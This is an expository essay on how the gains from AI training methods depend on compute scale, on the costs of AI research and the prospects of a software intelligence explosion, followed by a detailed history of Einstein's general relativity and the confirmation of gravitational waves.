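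Eight people built the Transformer, and others had already tried self-attention in 2016, so it wasn't the work of a lone genius. Somebody else would probably have combined the same pieces within a few years, but working on the same problem with similar hardware did not lead every group to that design. ConvS2S, another translation model from 2017, also avoided recurrence and was trained on the same kind of chips. It used about three times the compute of the base Transformer and scored two BLEU points lower on translation into German.

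## How much the gain from a new method depends on compute

Researchers measure savings like the Transformer's over ConvS2S with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method takes 600 hours to reach a given score and a new one takes 200 on the same chip, the gain is 3. People often quote a single gain for a method, which is accurate only if the method saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. If the gain grows with the size of the run, it is harder to tell how much of the progress came from the idea and how much from the compute.

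### Why a gain can grow

A language model's error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss has a floor above zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The part of the loss above this floor is the reducible error. In many experiments it falls roughly as A × C^(−a), where C is compute and A and a are constants that depend on the method. The larger a is, the faster the reducible error falls as compute grows.

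Suppose the reducible error is A₁ × C^(−a₁) for the old method and A₂ × C^(−a₂) for the new one. If the old method uses compute C, the new method matches it with some other amount, C′, for which

A₂ × C′^(−a₂) = A₁ × C^(−a₁)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the gain:

C/C′ = (A₁/A₂)^(1/a₂) × C^(1 − a₁/a₂)

If both errors fall at the same rate, the exponent of C is 0 and the gain is the same at every scale. If a₂ is larger than a₁, the gain keeps rising with C.

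For example, both methods might have an error of 2 after one hour on one chip. If a₁ is 0.06 and a₂ is 0.08, the gain is C^0.25, where C is compute in hours on that chip.

| Hours with the old method | Error | Hours with the new method for the same error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.15 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 million | 0.66 | 1 million | 100 |

The new method is the same in every row, but a historian who saw only the gains rising each year might attribute them to a series of new inventions.

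A better method can also look worse at first. If the new method's error after one hour were 2.2 instead of 2, its error would be higher than the old one's in every run shorter than about 117 hours and lower in every longer run. A researcher who could train for only 50 hours would probably drop it.

### The Transformer against the LSTM

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT looked for this pattern in language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the step size separately for each design. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. The exponent a was 0.093 for a Transformer with modern components and 0.067 for the LSTM.

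The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grew as the target error fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible error of 3.4, the level of a poor model with a perplexity of about 200. It needed 29 times as much to reach 2.5, a perplexity of about 80. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the two lines to the compute that researchers were using in 2017, the advantage was about 77-fold. Two earlier estimates, made with other methods, were 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold.

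The group also built a "retro" Transformer with components close to those of 2017. Its exponent was 0.089, nearly the same as the modern Transformer's, so the later components seem to save about the same share of compute at every scale. The saving is also small. The modern Transformer beat the retro one by a factor of only 1.33, although the later components, measured one at a time, should together have given a gain of 3.55. An ablation can exaggerate what a component contributed, because the other components were designed to work with it. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

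### Explaining a 22,000-fold gain

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of published language models and estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues found a much smaller gain in small networks. All the changes they tested, from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, together reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for three changes they had not tested raised the total to only about 76-fold. Those changes were better training text, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts, in which a network uses only some of its parts for each token.

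They suggest that most of the missing gain exists only in large runs. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a new rule for dividing compute between network size and training text for 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, so a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10. By that measure, the first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, make up 88 percent of the total.

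The new rule corrected the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. Those laws implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the network about five times bigger and train it on about twice as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from their Chinchilla experiments that the network and the text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. In Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the new rule gives a gain of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but about 18 at 10²⁴. They admit that nobody knows which rule many developers were following, so the factor of 3.7 is what the new rule could have saved, and the actual saving may have been different.

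Whether methods or chips improved faster therefore depends on how much compute a developer uses. Moore's law gives a 32-fold improvement in ten years. For someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods may have given only about a 20-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. For companies with the largest budgets, methods improved much faster than chips.

The rate of progress also depends on the method chosen for comparison. If a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with a growing budget, its gain over an LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2, provided that mixture-of-experts saves the same share of compute at every scale, so the second comparison shows no progress in methods. Forecasters who extend the 63 percent into the future assume that compute will keep growing.

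### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The largest network in these experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the usual count of six operations per parameter for each token. The estimate for 2023 extends the fitted lines to more than 60,000 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total gain would change if the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents were 25 percent larger or smaller. If the lines still pass through the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. If the constant A stays fixed instead, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, although the lines would then no longer fit the small networks. The two scale-dependent changes supply most of the gain in every version, which makes that finding much firmer than the estimate of 3,360 for the total gain.

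The choice of LSTM matters as well. The team used a single layer because two layers did worse at the sizes it tested. But the LSTMs that translated well in 2014 had several layers and were much bigger, so a deeper design might have closed some of the gap in large runs. During training, the LSTM's error signals travelled back only 32 tokens, although the passages were 128 tokens long. To keep the comparison fair, the team turned off dropout when it found that the LSTM learned better without it. Still, researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. The team concedes that thorough tuning at every size might give the LSTM a better exponent.

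Other evidence suggests that they understate how much depends on scale. They treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which its gain over an ordinary Transformer grows with compute. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, with one estimating it as sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and the other as twentyfold at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

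These estimates allow a rough test of Morris's guess that researchers could have managed with LSTMs. The two scale-dependent changes together give a gain of about 1,300 times at the 2023 compute budget. An LSTM would then have needed about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a notable Transformer of that year, nearly as much as GPT-4's training took. Compute for notable models has been growing about fourfold a year, so developers would have waited some five years longer for the same performance. Morris could be right that an LSTM would eventually have reached it, but the delay is long, and the estimate leaves out the chip time that recurrence wastes. The gain is also a precedent for Byrnes's thousandfold saving from a brain-like method, though only in large runs.

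### What new methods cost to find

A method that helps only in large training runs may still take little compute to invent. Barnett looked at 36 innovations used in training two openly available language models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each one, he found the paper that introduced it and, where he could, added up the compute used in its experiments.

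Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations. Most were ways of doing the same calculation more efficiently, so nobody had to train a whole network to check the answer. But some needed a lot of hardware. For example, researchers tested ZeRO, which divides a large network's memory among many chips, on hardware about as fast as fifty H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. If nobody had been allowed more compute than it took to train GPT-2, about half would have been possible. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half, and perhaps more if researchers had used compute more sparingly.

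Some of his innovations also appear in the MIT experiments, so we can compare what they cost with what they saved.

| Innovation | FLOP in the original experiments | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 352 over an LSTM at 2023 compute (extrapolated) |
| RMSNorm, a way of keeping numbers inside the network in range, 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.09 |
| SwiGLU, a new kind of unit, 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.17 |
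| Rotary encoding, a way of marking word order, 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.44 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 3.7 at 2023 compute (calculated) |

The Transformer saved far more compute than the other methods and took the least to develop. Testing SwiGLU took about fourteen times as much compute and saved users about 15 percent. Barnett's results are therefore compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, since he estimates how much compute the inventors used and they estimate how much users saved. A team can invent a method with little compute, as the Transformer's designers did, but most of the savings come only when someone trains much larger networks.

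The Chinchilla laws were different because compute was important for the discovery itself. Their experiments took about 2,600 times as much compute as the Transformer's, and eight times the 2023 budget in the MIT study. People had already drawn wrong conclusions from smaller runs. Kaplan's laws and the Chinchilla laws give similar results at around 10²⁰ FLOP, and later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of his networks.

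Barnett also found that the compute used for new methods grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed negligible compute. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more money as well as buying better chips. Experiments were larger where researchers had more hardware, so the growth may reflect the compute available rather than what later ideas needed.

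His totals leave out most failed experiments, which researchers seldom publish, and most later tests of a method by other teams on larger networks. His total for the Transformer, 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, excludes the 2014 experiments on attention and the increasingly large runs that, as Patel pointed out to Sutskever, persuaded people to adopt the architecture.

The missing part could be very large. The experiments Barnett counted add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of what it took to train GPT-4. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. At that ratio, a company that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its final runs would use 1.8 × 10²⁶ for experiments, about 120 times Barnett's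 total. Some of those experiments must be failures and large-scale tests, but others are probably routine tuning or models that the company never released. The split shows that companies think experiments are worth the money, but not how many they need.

### When AI systems do the research

AI companies now use their own models for research. Some people expect that if these companies had almost unlimited researchers but no more chips, there would be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems find better methods, become more capable as a result, and find still better methods even faster. The main objection is that researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and experiments need compute.

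Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, examined this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 post. He uses a formula that economists apply to workers and machines. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the amount of compute, both equal to 1 today. The speed of progress is then

(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, adding researchers makes L^ρ shrink towards 0, and the speed can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ).

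| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 100,000 times the labour | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 316 | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of −0.4 for American manufacturing, which would limit AI progress to about six times its present speed. Davidson thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The manufacturing studies measured what happened when factories hired somewhat more workers, and he doubts they apply to research done by minds that are far more numerous, faster and cleverer. Better methods would also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware,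 at 10 to 40 percent.

A sceptic can answer that researchers learn much about large models only from large experiments, and that better methods don't allow more of those experiments. Davidson replies that over the past ten years training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of large experiments has fallen, but methods have kept improving. He also expects AI researchers to learn more from small experiments.

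The MIT results matter for that last hope because small experiments can miss the best methods if most of their advantage appears in large runs, as in the example of the researcher with 50 hours. Conversely, Forethought argues that with enough compute, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so easily that anyone would notice. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's better exponent with small networks and eight graphics cards. Small experiments can therefore reveal such a method if researchers compare how quickly errors fall rather than single results, although the Chinchilla case shows that this comparison can also go wrong.

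Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model's capability equals its compute multiplied by the quality of its methods, but that quality above the level of the compute adds nothing. With a compute of 10, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar formula to show how AI research on a fixed number of chips could stall. But they also offer another reading of the MIT results, in which researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their budgets were growing and such methods gave the largest gains. If chips became scarce, people or AI systems might look for methods that suit small runs, and might find them. We can't tell from the history which reading is right, because AI companies have never had to work for long with a fixed amount of compute.

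Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure whether AI research is already speeding itself up. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From past trends, they estimate that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes methods about 1 percent more efficient, and that a 15 percent efficiency gain raises the index by about one point. If each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive, that is enough to produce another point, and progress accelerates without more chips or people.

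Cunningham and colleagues put the actual productivity gain at about 9 percent a point. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that its Claude models made them four times as productive. The best public Claude model was by then 16 points above the February 2025 version, whose benefit was close to zero, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, which would make the true gain per point lower. They also think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

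The 15 percent threshold is uncertain because it assumes that methods become three times as efficient each year. If the true rate is 2.1 times, as in the MIT reconstruction, the threshold is about 23 percent, and it would probably be higher still with compute held fixed. But Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year, which covers every stage of training. At that rate, the threshold would be about 7 percent, and the acceleration would already be under way. Outsiders can't easily choose between these rates, because companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024.

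An experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives some direct evidence of what AI agents can do in research with more compute. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of computing. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and their returns fell off much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task. AI agents also need chips to run on, and if the supply is fixed, those chips are unavailable for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

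## What Einstein had to go on, and how gravitational waves were confirmed

Yudkowsky was largely right that Einstein built general relativity without much new data. But Einstein had plenty of old data, and the work took him eight years, including more than two when he held to a wrong version of the theory. Many of his notebooks, letters and calculations survive, so historians can say fairly precisely what he knew and when. He predicted gravitational waves within about half a year of reaching the right theory. Other physicists argued until the 1980s about what the theory implied about these waves, and nobody detected one directly until 2015.

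### What he knew before 1915

Many discoveries in physics begin with new measurements. Einstein found special relativity, his 1905 theory of space and time, in equations that summed up a century of experiments on electricity and magnetism (Norton, 2020, *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*). He had less evidence to go on for general relativity, and most of it was old.

| What Einstein had | What he got from it |
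|---|---|
| James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, and the constant speed of light | Special relativity, and a model for how gravity might spread through space |
| The observation that all bodies fall alike | His main clue to the nature of gravity |
| Newton's law of gravity | Results that a new theory had to reproduce when gravity is weak and motion is slow |
| Conservation of energy and momentum | A test that ruled out candidate equations |
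| An unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit | A number to check a theory against |
| Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces | The mathematics of the final theory |

Einstein's problem in 1907 was that two of these clashed. According to special relativity, no influence travels faster than light, but in Newton's law gravity acts instantly at any distance. Einstein first tried to write a law of gravity that obeys special relativity. In the resulting theory, a body's sideways motion and internal energy both affected how fast it fell. That contradicted the observation that all bodies fall at the same rate, so he gave the theory up.

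Physicists had tested this observation thoroughly. According to *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), Newton confirmed it with pendulums to one part in a thousand, and the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös confirmed it to about one part in a billion. Einstein recalled in 1933 that he had trusted it before he knew of Eötvös's experiments, so the older, less precise evidence was enough for him.

He then turned the rule into a principle. If a rocket pulls a closed box upwards through empty space, faster and faster, and someone inside lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor rises to meet both at the same moment, as if they had fallen under gravity. Einstein assumed that no experiment in the box could distinguish the two situations. A beam of light crossing the box would seem to curve downwards as the floor rose, so gravity must bend light too. By 1911 he had worked out that the effect should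 be large enough to see in starlight passing close to the Sun.

The principle suggested what a theory of gravity might look like, but didn't supply the equations. In 1912 Einstein found that his theory of unchanging gravitational fields violated the conservation of momentum, and he weakened the principle to save the conservation law. Norton argues that requirements like this one guided Einstein as much as his famous thought experiments did. The requirements also rested on a great deal of evidence. Newton's law alone, which the new theory had to approximate, summarised more than two centuries of astronomy.

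### The theory that failed

By 1912 Einstein thought of gravity as a curvature of space and time, but he didn't know the mathematics needed to describe it. He asked for help from Marcel Grossmann, a former classmate who had become a professor of mathematics in Zurich. Grossmann introduced him to Riemann's work, which makes it possible to measure how curved a space is from inside it. For example, a surveyor who never leaves the ground could discover that the Earth is round, because the angles of a very large triangle on its surface add up to more than 180 degrees.

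Einstein nearly had the answer that winter. In *Arch and scaffold*, the historians Janssen and Renn (2015) report that his notebook contains the equations he published on 4 November 1915, three weeks before the final ones. He and Grossmann rejected them because they couldn't see how to satisfy all their physical requirements at once, including agreement with Newton's law. In 1913 they published a substitute, which historians call the Entwurf ("outline") theory.

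Einstein could test his theory against Mercury's elliptical orbit. The point of the orbit nearest the Sun, the perihelion, slowly shifts around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explained a shift of about 530 arcseconds (each 1/3,600 of a degree) per century, but the observed shift was about 45 arcseconds larger, with an uncertainty of 5. Some astronomers suspected that an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan, caused the difference.

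In June 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso, an engineer, calculated the motion of Mercury's perihelion predicted by the Entwurf theory. Janssen and Renn (2021) transcribe their notes in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*. Einstein got 1,821 arcseconds a century, more than three times the effect of the other planets, and wrote "independently checked" beside it. The two men had used a value for the Sun's mass that was ten times too large, and because the calculation squares the mass, their result was a hundred times too large. The correct prediction was 18 arcseconds, less than half of the motion that the other planets don't explain.

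Einstein didn't publish the figure, and he kept working on the theory. He and Besso looked for other effects that might account for the remaining 25 arcseconds or so, such as the Sun's rotation, but its effect was far too small and in the wrong direction. Janssen and Renn think carrying on was reasonable. A prediction of 1,800 arcseconds would have refuted the theory, but a prediction of 18 might only have meant that something else was also acting on Mercury.

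Einstein couldn't have used the available data to choose between theories in any case. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had proposed a simpler theory, but when Besso used it to calculate Mercury's motion in 1914, it also failed to explain the drift. The Sun's gravity didn't bend passing starlight at all in Nordström's theory and bent it by 0.83 arcseconds in Einstein's, but nobody had yet measured the bending.

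### How far Mercury turned him back

Einstein gave up the Entwurf theory in the autumn of 1915, mainly because of a problem with rotation. Someone on a merry-go-round feels an outward pull, and Einstein wanted to treat that pull as a form of gravity. To do so, his equations had to hold for empty space as described by a rotating observer. In 1913 he had checked whether they did, made several mistakes, and wrongly concluded that they did. In September 1915 he repeated the calculation and found that they didn't. In October he discovered that his proof that no other equations were possible was also wrong.

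Historians disagree about Mercury's part in Einstein's decision to abandon the theory. Janssen has argued that the problem with rotation was decisive. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, replies that Einstein connected the two problems because he had used the same approximation for both. On her account, he mistakenly thought in 1913 that he had solved the problem with rotation, and this let him hope that further terms would correct the 18 arcseconds. When he found the mistake, he wrote to the astronomer Erwin Freundlich that the result for Mercury must have the same fault. That November he also listed the 18 arcseconds among his reasons for abandoning the theory.

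Both accounts fit the fact that Einstein kept his theory for two years after learning that it gave the wrong value for Mercury. He seems to have counted that error against the theory only after he found a contradiction in the theory itself, which he could have found in 1913 by checking his algebra.

He then published four papers on four consecutive Thursdays in November. The first returned to the equations in the old notebook, and the next extended them to every system of coordinates, with the help of a doubtful assumption about matter. The third, on 18 November, dealt with Mercury. In the new theory, the perihelion moves during each orbit by

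6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the strength of gravity, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the ellipse and e a measure of how stretched it is. For the Sun, GM/c² is about 1.48 kilometres. For Mercury, a is 57.9 million kilometres and e is 0.206, which gives 0.1035 arcseconds an orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds. The Entwurf theory has 2.5π in place of 6π, which gives 18.

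The agreement was strong evidence for the theory, even though astronomers had known about the drift for more than half a century, because the formula contains no number that Einstein could have adjusted to fit it. He did change the equations once more, on 25 November, when he dropped the assumption about matter and reached the final version. That change did not affect the result for Mercury, because it makes a difference only inside matter and the planet moves through nearly empty space.

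The mathematician David Hilbert, who was looking for the same equations, congratulated Einstein on calculating so quickly. Einstein didn't tell Hilbert that he had done much the same calculation with Besso in 1913, and he didn't thank Besso in the paper.

Yudkowsky's account is therefore wrong about Mercury on one important point. Einstein used the planet's orbit to check the finished theory, but he had already used it to check an unfinished one, which failed. Einstein is partly to blame for the simpler story. *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015) calls the tale of a lone genius following beautiful mathematics a myth that he did more than anyone to spread. He later said that only a mathematical principle could have led to the equations. Janssen and Renn call such statements "highly misleading", because he had used the physics of the failed theory as a scaffold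 for the new one.

Einstein's version is also partly true, because in 1912 he had written down nearly the right equations and rejected them for physical reasons that turned out to be mistaken. He came to believe that neglecting mathematical simplicity had delayed him by three years, according to Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*.

### Why gravity should make waves

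Suppose something shoved the Sun sideways. In Newton's theory, the pull on the Earth would change at once. If gravity travels at the speed of light, the Earth would keep falling towards the Sun's old position for about eight minutes. If the Sun shook back and forth, the changes in its pull would travel outwards like ripples on a pond. Two stars circling each other would also send out waves. Two equal stars look the same after half a turn, so their wave repeats twice in each orbit.

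This reasoning doesn't need general relativity. In 1776 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out that a delay in gravity would make orbits shrink, though he later decided the effect was too small to observe. Kennefick, in *Controversies in the History of the Radiation Reaction problem in General Relativity*, adds that Henri Poincaré suggested in 1908 that planets lose energy to gravitational waves. But a delay alone doesn't determine how strong the waves are, or prove that they carry energy.

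Einstein's theory gave a definite description. In 1916 he simplified his equations by assuming that gravity was weak, and they took a form much like Maxwell's equations, which have light waves among their solutions. A gravitational wave stretches distances in one direction while it squeezes them in the direction at right angles, and then does the reverse. In 1918 he corrected errors in this work and derived what physicists call the quadrupole formula, which gives the energy that moving masses send out as waves. (He was still wrong by a factor of two, which the British astronomer Arthur Eddington put right in 1922.)

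For two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ on a circular orbit at a distance r from each other, the corrected formula gives a power of

(32/5) × G⁴m₁²m₂²(m₁ + m₂)/(c⁵r⁵)

The Earth and the Sun together give off about 200 watts in gravitational waves, enough to power a few incandescent light bulbs. The power is inversely proportional to the fifth power of the distance between the two objects, so halving the distance makes the waves 32 times as powerful. Only very heavy objects that are very close together produce waves strong enough to detect.

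Einstein had predicted gravitational waves by calculation, but he had derived his formula for weak gravity. He hadn't shown that it applied to the most likely sources of the waves, which were stars that hold each other in orbit by their own gravity.

### Einstein changes his mind

In 1936 Einstein and his assistant Nathan Rosen tried to describe a gravitational wave with the full equations instead of the simplified ones. Every solution they found had a place where some quantity became infinite. They concluded that the waves couldn't exist, and sent a paper saying so to the *Physical Review*. The editor showed it to a referee, who found a mistake. Einstein replied angrily that he had not authorised the editor to show it to anyone, and withdrew the paper.

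The mistake was in the coordinates, which produced the infinities that Einstein and Rosen had found. Similarly, the North Pole has no definite longitude because all the lines of longitude meet there, but someone standing at the pole would notice nothing strange about the ground. The physicist Howard Robertson explained the problem to Einstein's next assistant, Leopold Infeld, who passed the explanation on to Einstein. Robertson was also the anonymous referee, according to *A Brief History of Gravitational Waves* (2016). Einstein rewrote the paper before another journal printed it. In a lecture around that time, he said he didn't know whether gravitational waves existed.

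The revised paper still raised the possibility that orbiting stars lose no energy to waves, and Rosen never came to believe in them. The argument revived after the Second World War, when theorists tried to calculate what the waves do to a pair of stars. Kennefick's history includes these answers, all from the same theory:

| Who | What happens to the stars' energy |
|---|---|
| Lev Landau and Evgenii Lifschitz, 1941 | They lose it, as the formula predicts |
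| Ning Hu, 1947 | They gain it |
| Infeld and Adrian Scheidegger, 1951 | It doesn't change |
| Andrzej Trautman, 1958 | They lose it, but not quite at the predicted rate |
| Asher Peres, 1959 | They gain it (corrected in 1960 to a loss) |
| S. F. Smith and Peter Havas, 1965 | They gain it |
| Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar and Paul Esposito, 1970 | They lose it, as the formula predicts |

These were capable people, but the equations are too complicated to solve exactly for two moving bodies, and each method of approximation involved choices that could change the answer. Hu first calculated a loss of energy, then noticed an error and ended up with a gain. No known pair of stars lost energy fast enough for astronomers to measure, so physicists couldn't check their answers against observations.

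Theorists did settle by thought alone whether the waves carry energy. Rosen had suggested in 1955 that they don't. At a conference in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in 1957, Felix Pirani described how a passing wave would move nearby particles relative to each other. Richard Feynman then asked his audience to imagine a particle lying beside a stick. The wave would rub the particle back and forth along the stick, and the friction would produce heat. The energy for that heat must come from the wave. Hermann Bondi published a similar argument the same year.

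Bondi still wasn't sure that orbiting stars give off gravitational waves. An astronaut in orbit floats because she is falling freely, and in general relativity a body in free fall isn't really accelerating. Two stars in orbit are also falling freely, so it wasn't obvious why they should produce waves. Bondi's later work helped persuade most specialists that they do. The argument mostly stopped after about 1965, partly because the question seemed to have no practical importance.

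### Weber's bars and a pulsar

The American physicist Joseph Weber began looking for gravitational waves before anyone could tell him which objects in the sky might produce them or what frequency to look for. In the 1960s he built detectors from large metal bars that a passing wave should set ringing. In 1969 he announced that he was detecting waves much stronger than any theory could explain. After years of controversy, physicists discounted his results. Weber had collected data without a theory of the sources and drew the wrong conclusion from them, but his claims brought many more experimenters into the field.

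Better evidence came from astronomers who were looking for something else. A pulsar is a collapsed star that sends out a beam of radio waves as it spins, so radio telescopes receive regular pulses. In 1974 Russell Hulse, a graduate student, was using the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico to search for pulsars with his supervisor, Joseph Taylor. Hulse found one whose period seemed to change each time he measured it, and at first he crossed out the conflicting measurements. The pulsar was orbiting another star every eight hours, or just under, so its pulses bunched up when it moved towards the Earth and spread out when it moved away.

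This gave astronomers an extremely accurate clock in a tight orbit. According to the quadrupole formula, the orbital period should shorten by about 76 millionths of a second a year. That is too little to notice in one orbit, but the effect builds up because each orbit is slightly shorter than the last. After six years the stars should reach their closest point about a second and a half earlier than they would if the period were constant. By 1980 Taylor and his colleagues had measured a shortening that agreed with the formula to within about 20 percent.

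In *Relativistic Lighthouses*, Kennefick (2014) argues that the measurement at first made the theoretical dispute livelier. Agreement with the formula supports general relativity only if the formula follows from the theory, and several specialists complained in 1976 that nobody had properly shown this for such stars. According to *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016), the controversy was effectively over by 1985, after better derivations and data agreed. Hulse and Taylor won the Nobel Prize in 1993.

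Many people call the pulsar an indirect detection. Kennefick reports the objection that detectors on Earth also use light to track the motion of masses and infer the wave from that motion. The main difference is that the pulsar shows waves leaving their source, while a detector on Earth shows them arriving.

### The detection in 2015

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two sites, one in Washington State and one in Louisiana. At each site, a laser beam splits and travels down two 4-kilometre arms at right angles, with a mirror at the end of each. When the beams meet again, how their light waves combine depends on the difference between the arms' lengths. A gravitational wave lengthens one arm while shortening the other, so it changes the combined light.

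On 14 September 2015 both sites recorded a signal that lasted about a fifth of a second. Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, put its peak strain at 1.0 × 10⁻²¹. Strain is the change in the difference between the arms divided by the length of an arm, so the change was

10⁻²¹ × 4,000 m = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m

or about one four-hundredth of the width of a proton. To measure this, the team hung each mirror from a chain of four pendulums and reduced the shaking of the ground more than ten-billionfold. The light bounced back and forth in each arm, which multiplied the wave's effect on it by 300.

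The signal reached Louisiana about 7 milliseconds before it reached Washington State. Its frequency rose from 35 to 250 cycles a second as two objects spiralled together. The rate of this rise depends on their masses, because heavier pairs lose energy and close in faster. A short calculation based on the quadrupole formula gave a combined mass of at least about 70 Suns, before correcting for the expansion of the universe. To circle each other 75 times a second, the objects had to be only about 350 kilometres apart. Black holes are the only known objects heavy and small enough to do this without touching.

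Theorists needed large computer simulations to model the collision itself, because gravity there is far too strong for Einstein's approximation. They learned to simulate merging black holes reliably only in the decade before the detection. These simulations helped them predict the shape of the signal. The team searched for such shapes by sliding them along the data and looking for a close match, much as a convolution slides a detector across a picture.

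A program that looked for any unusual burst at both sites, without a predicted shape, flagged this signal within three minutes, so the simulations weren't needed to notice it. But comparing the signal with predicted shapes made the result more certain. Noise would imitate such a signal less than once in 22,500 years in the general search, and less than once in 203,000 years in the search for predicted shapes. The comparison also showed that black holes of 36 and 29 solar masses had merged into one of 62, and that the missing three solar masses had gone into the waves. A weaker signal might be missed without a predicted shape.

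The detection needed far more people and money than the prediction. The paper reporting the detection had 1,004 authors, according to Inside Science's *Gravitational Waves Spotted, Confirming Einstein's Ripples In Spacetime* (2016). In *Bipartisan Excitement Distinguishes Hearing on Discovery of Gravitational Waves*, AIP's FYI (2016) put LIGO's total cost at $1.1 billion and reported that the US Congress had nearly blocked its funding in 1990 and 1991. KPBS (2016) reported $1.5 billion, including money from other countries. LIGO searched between 2002 and 2010 without detecting any gravitational waves. An upgrade then made it three to five times more sensitive in its best range of frequencies, so it could detect sources three to five times farther away, in a volume of space 27 to 125 times as large.

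### Where thought was enough

Einstein needed no new experiment to invent general relativity, but he did need older evidence. The fact that all bodies fall at the same rate was his only reason to reject his first attempt of 1907, and Newton's law was all he had to test his equations against in the winter of 1912. Mercury's orbit also helped, but it probably wasn't necessary, since the problem with rotation was reason enough to start again.

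Reasoning greatly narrowed the possible theories but left more than one. It led Einstein to a wrong theory in 1913, the Entwurf theory, and Nordström to another, and both men had good arguments for their theories. To know which theory was true, physicists needed observations. Einstein's final theory predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by 1.7 arcseconds, about twice the Entwurf value, and astronomers measured roughly that amount during an eclipse in 1919. In 1952 Einstein told the physicist Max Born that the equations would be convincing even without such tests, but he had also been convinced by the Entwurf theory.

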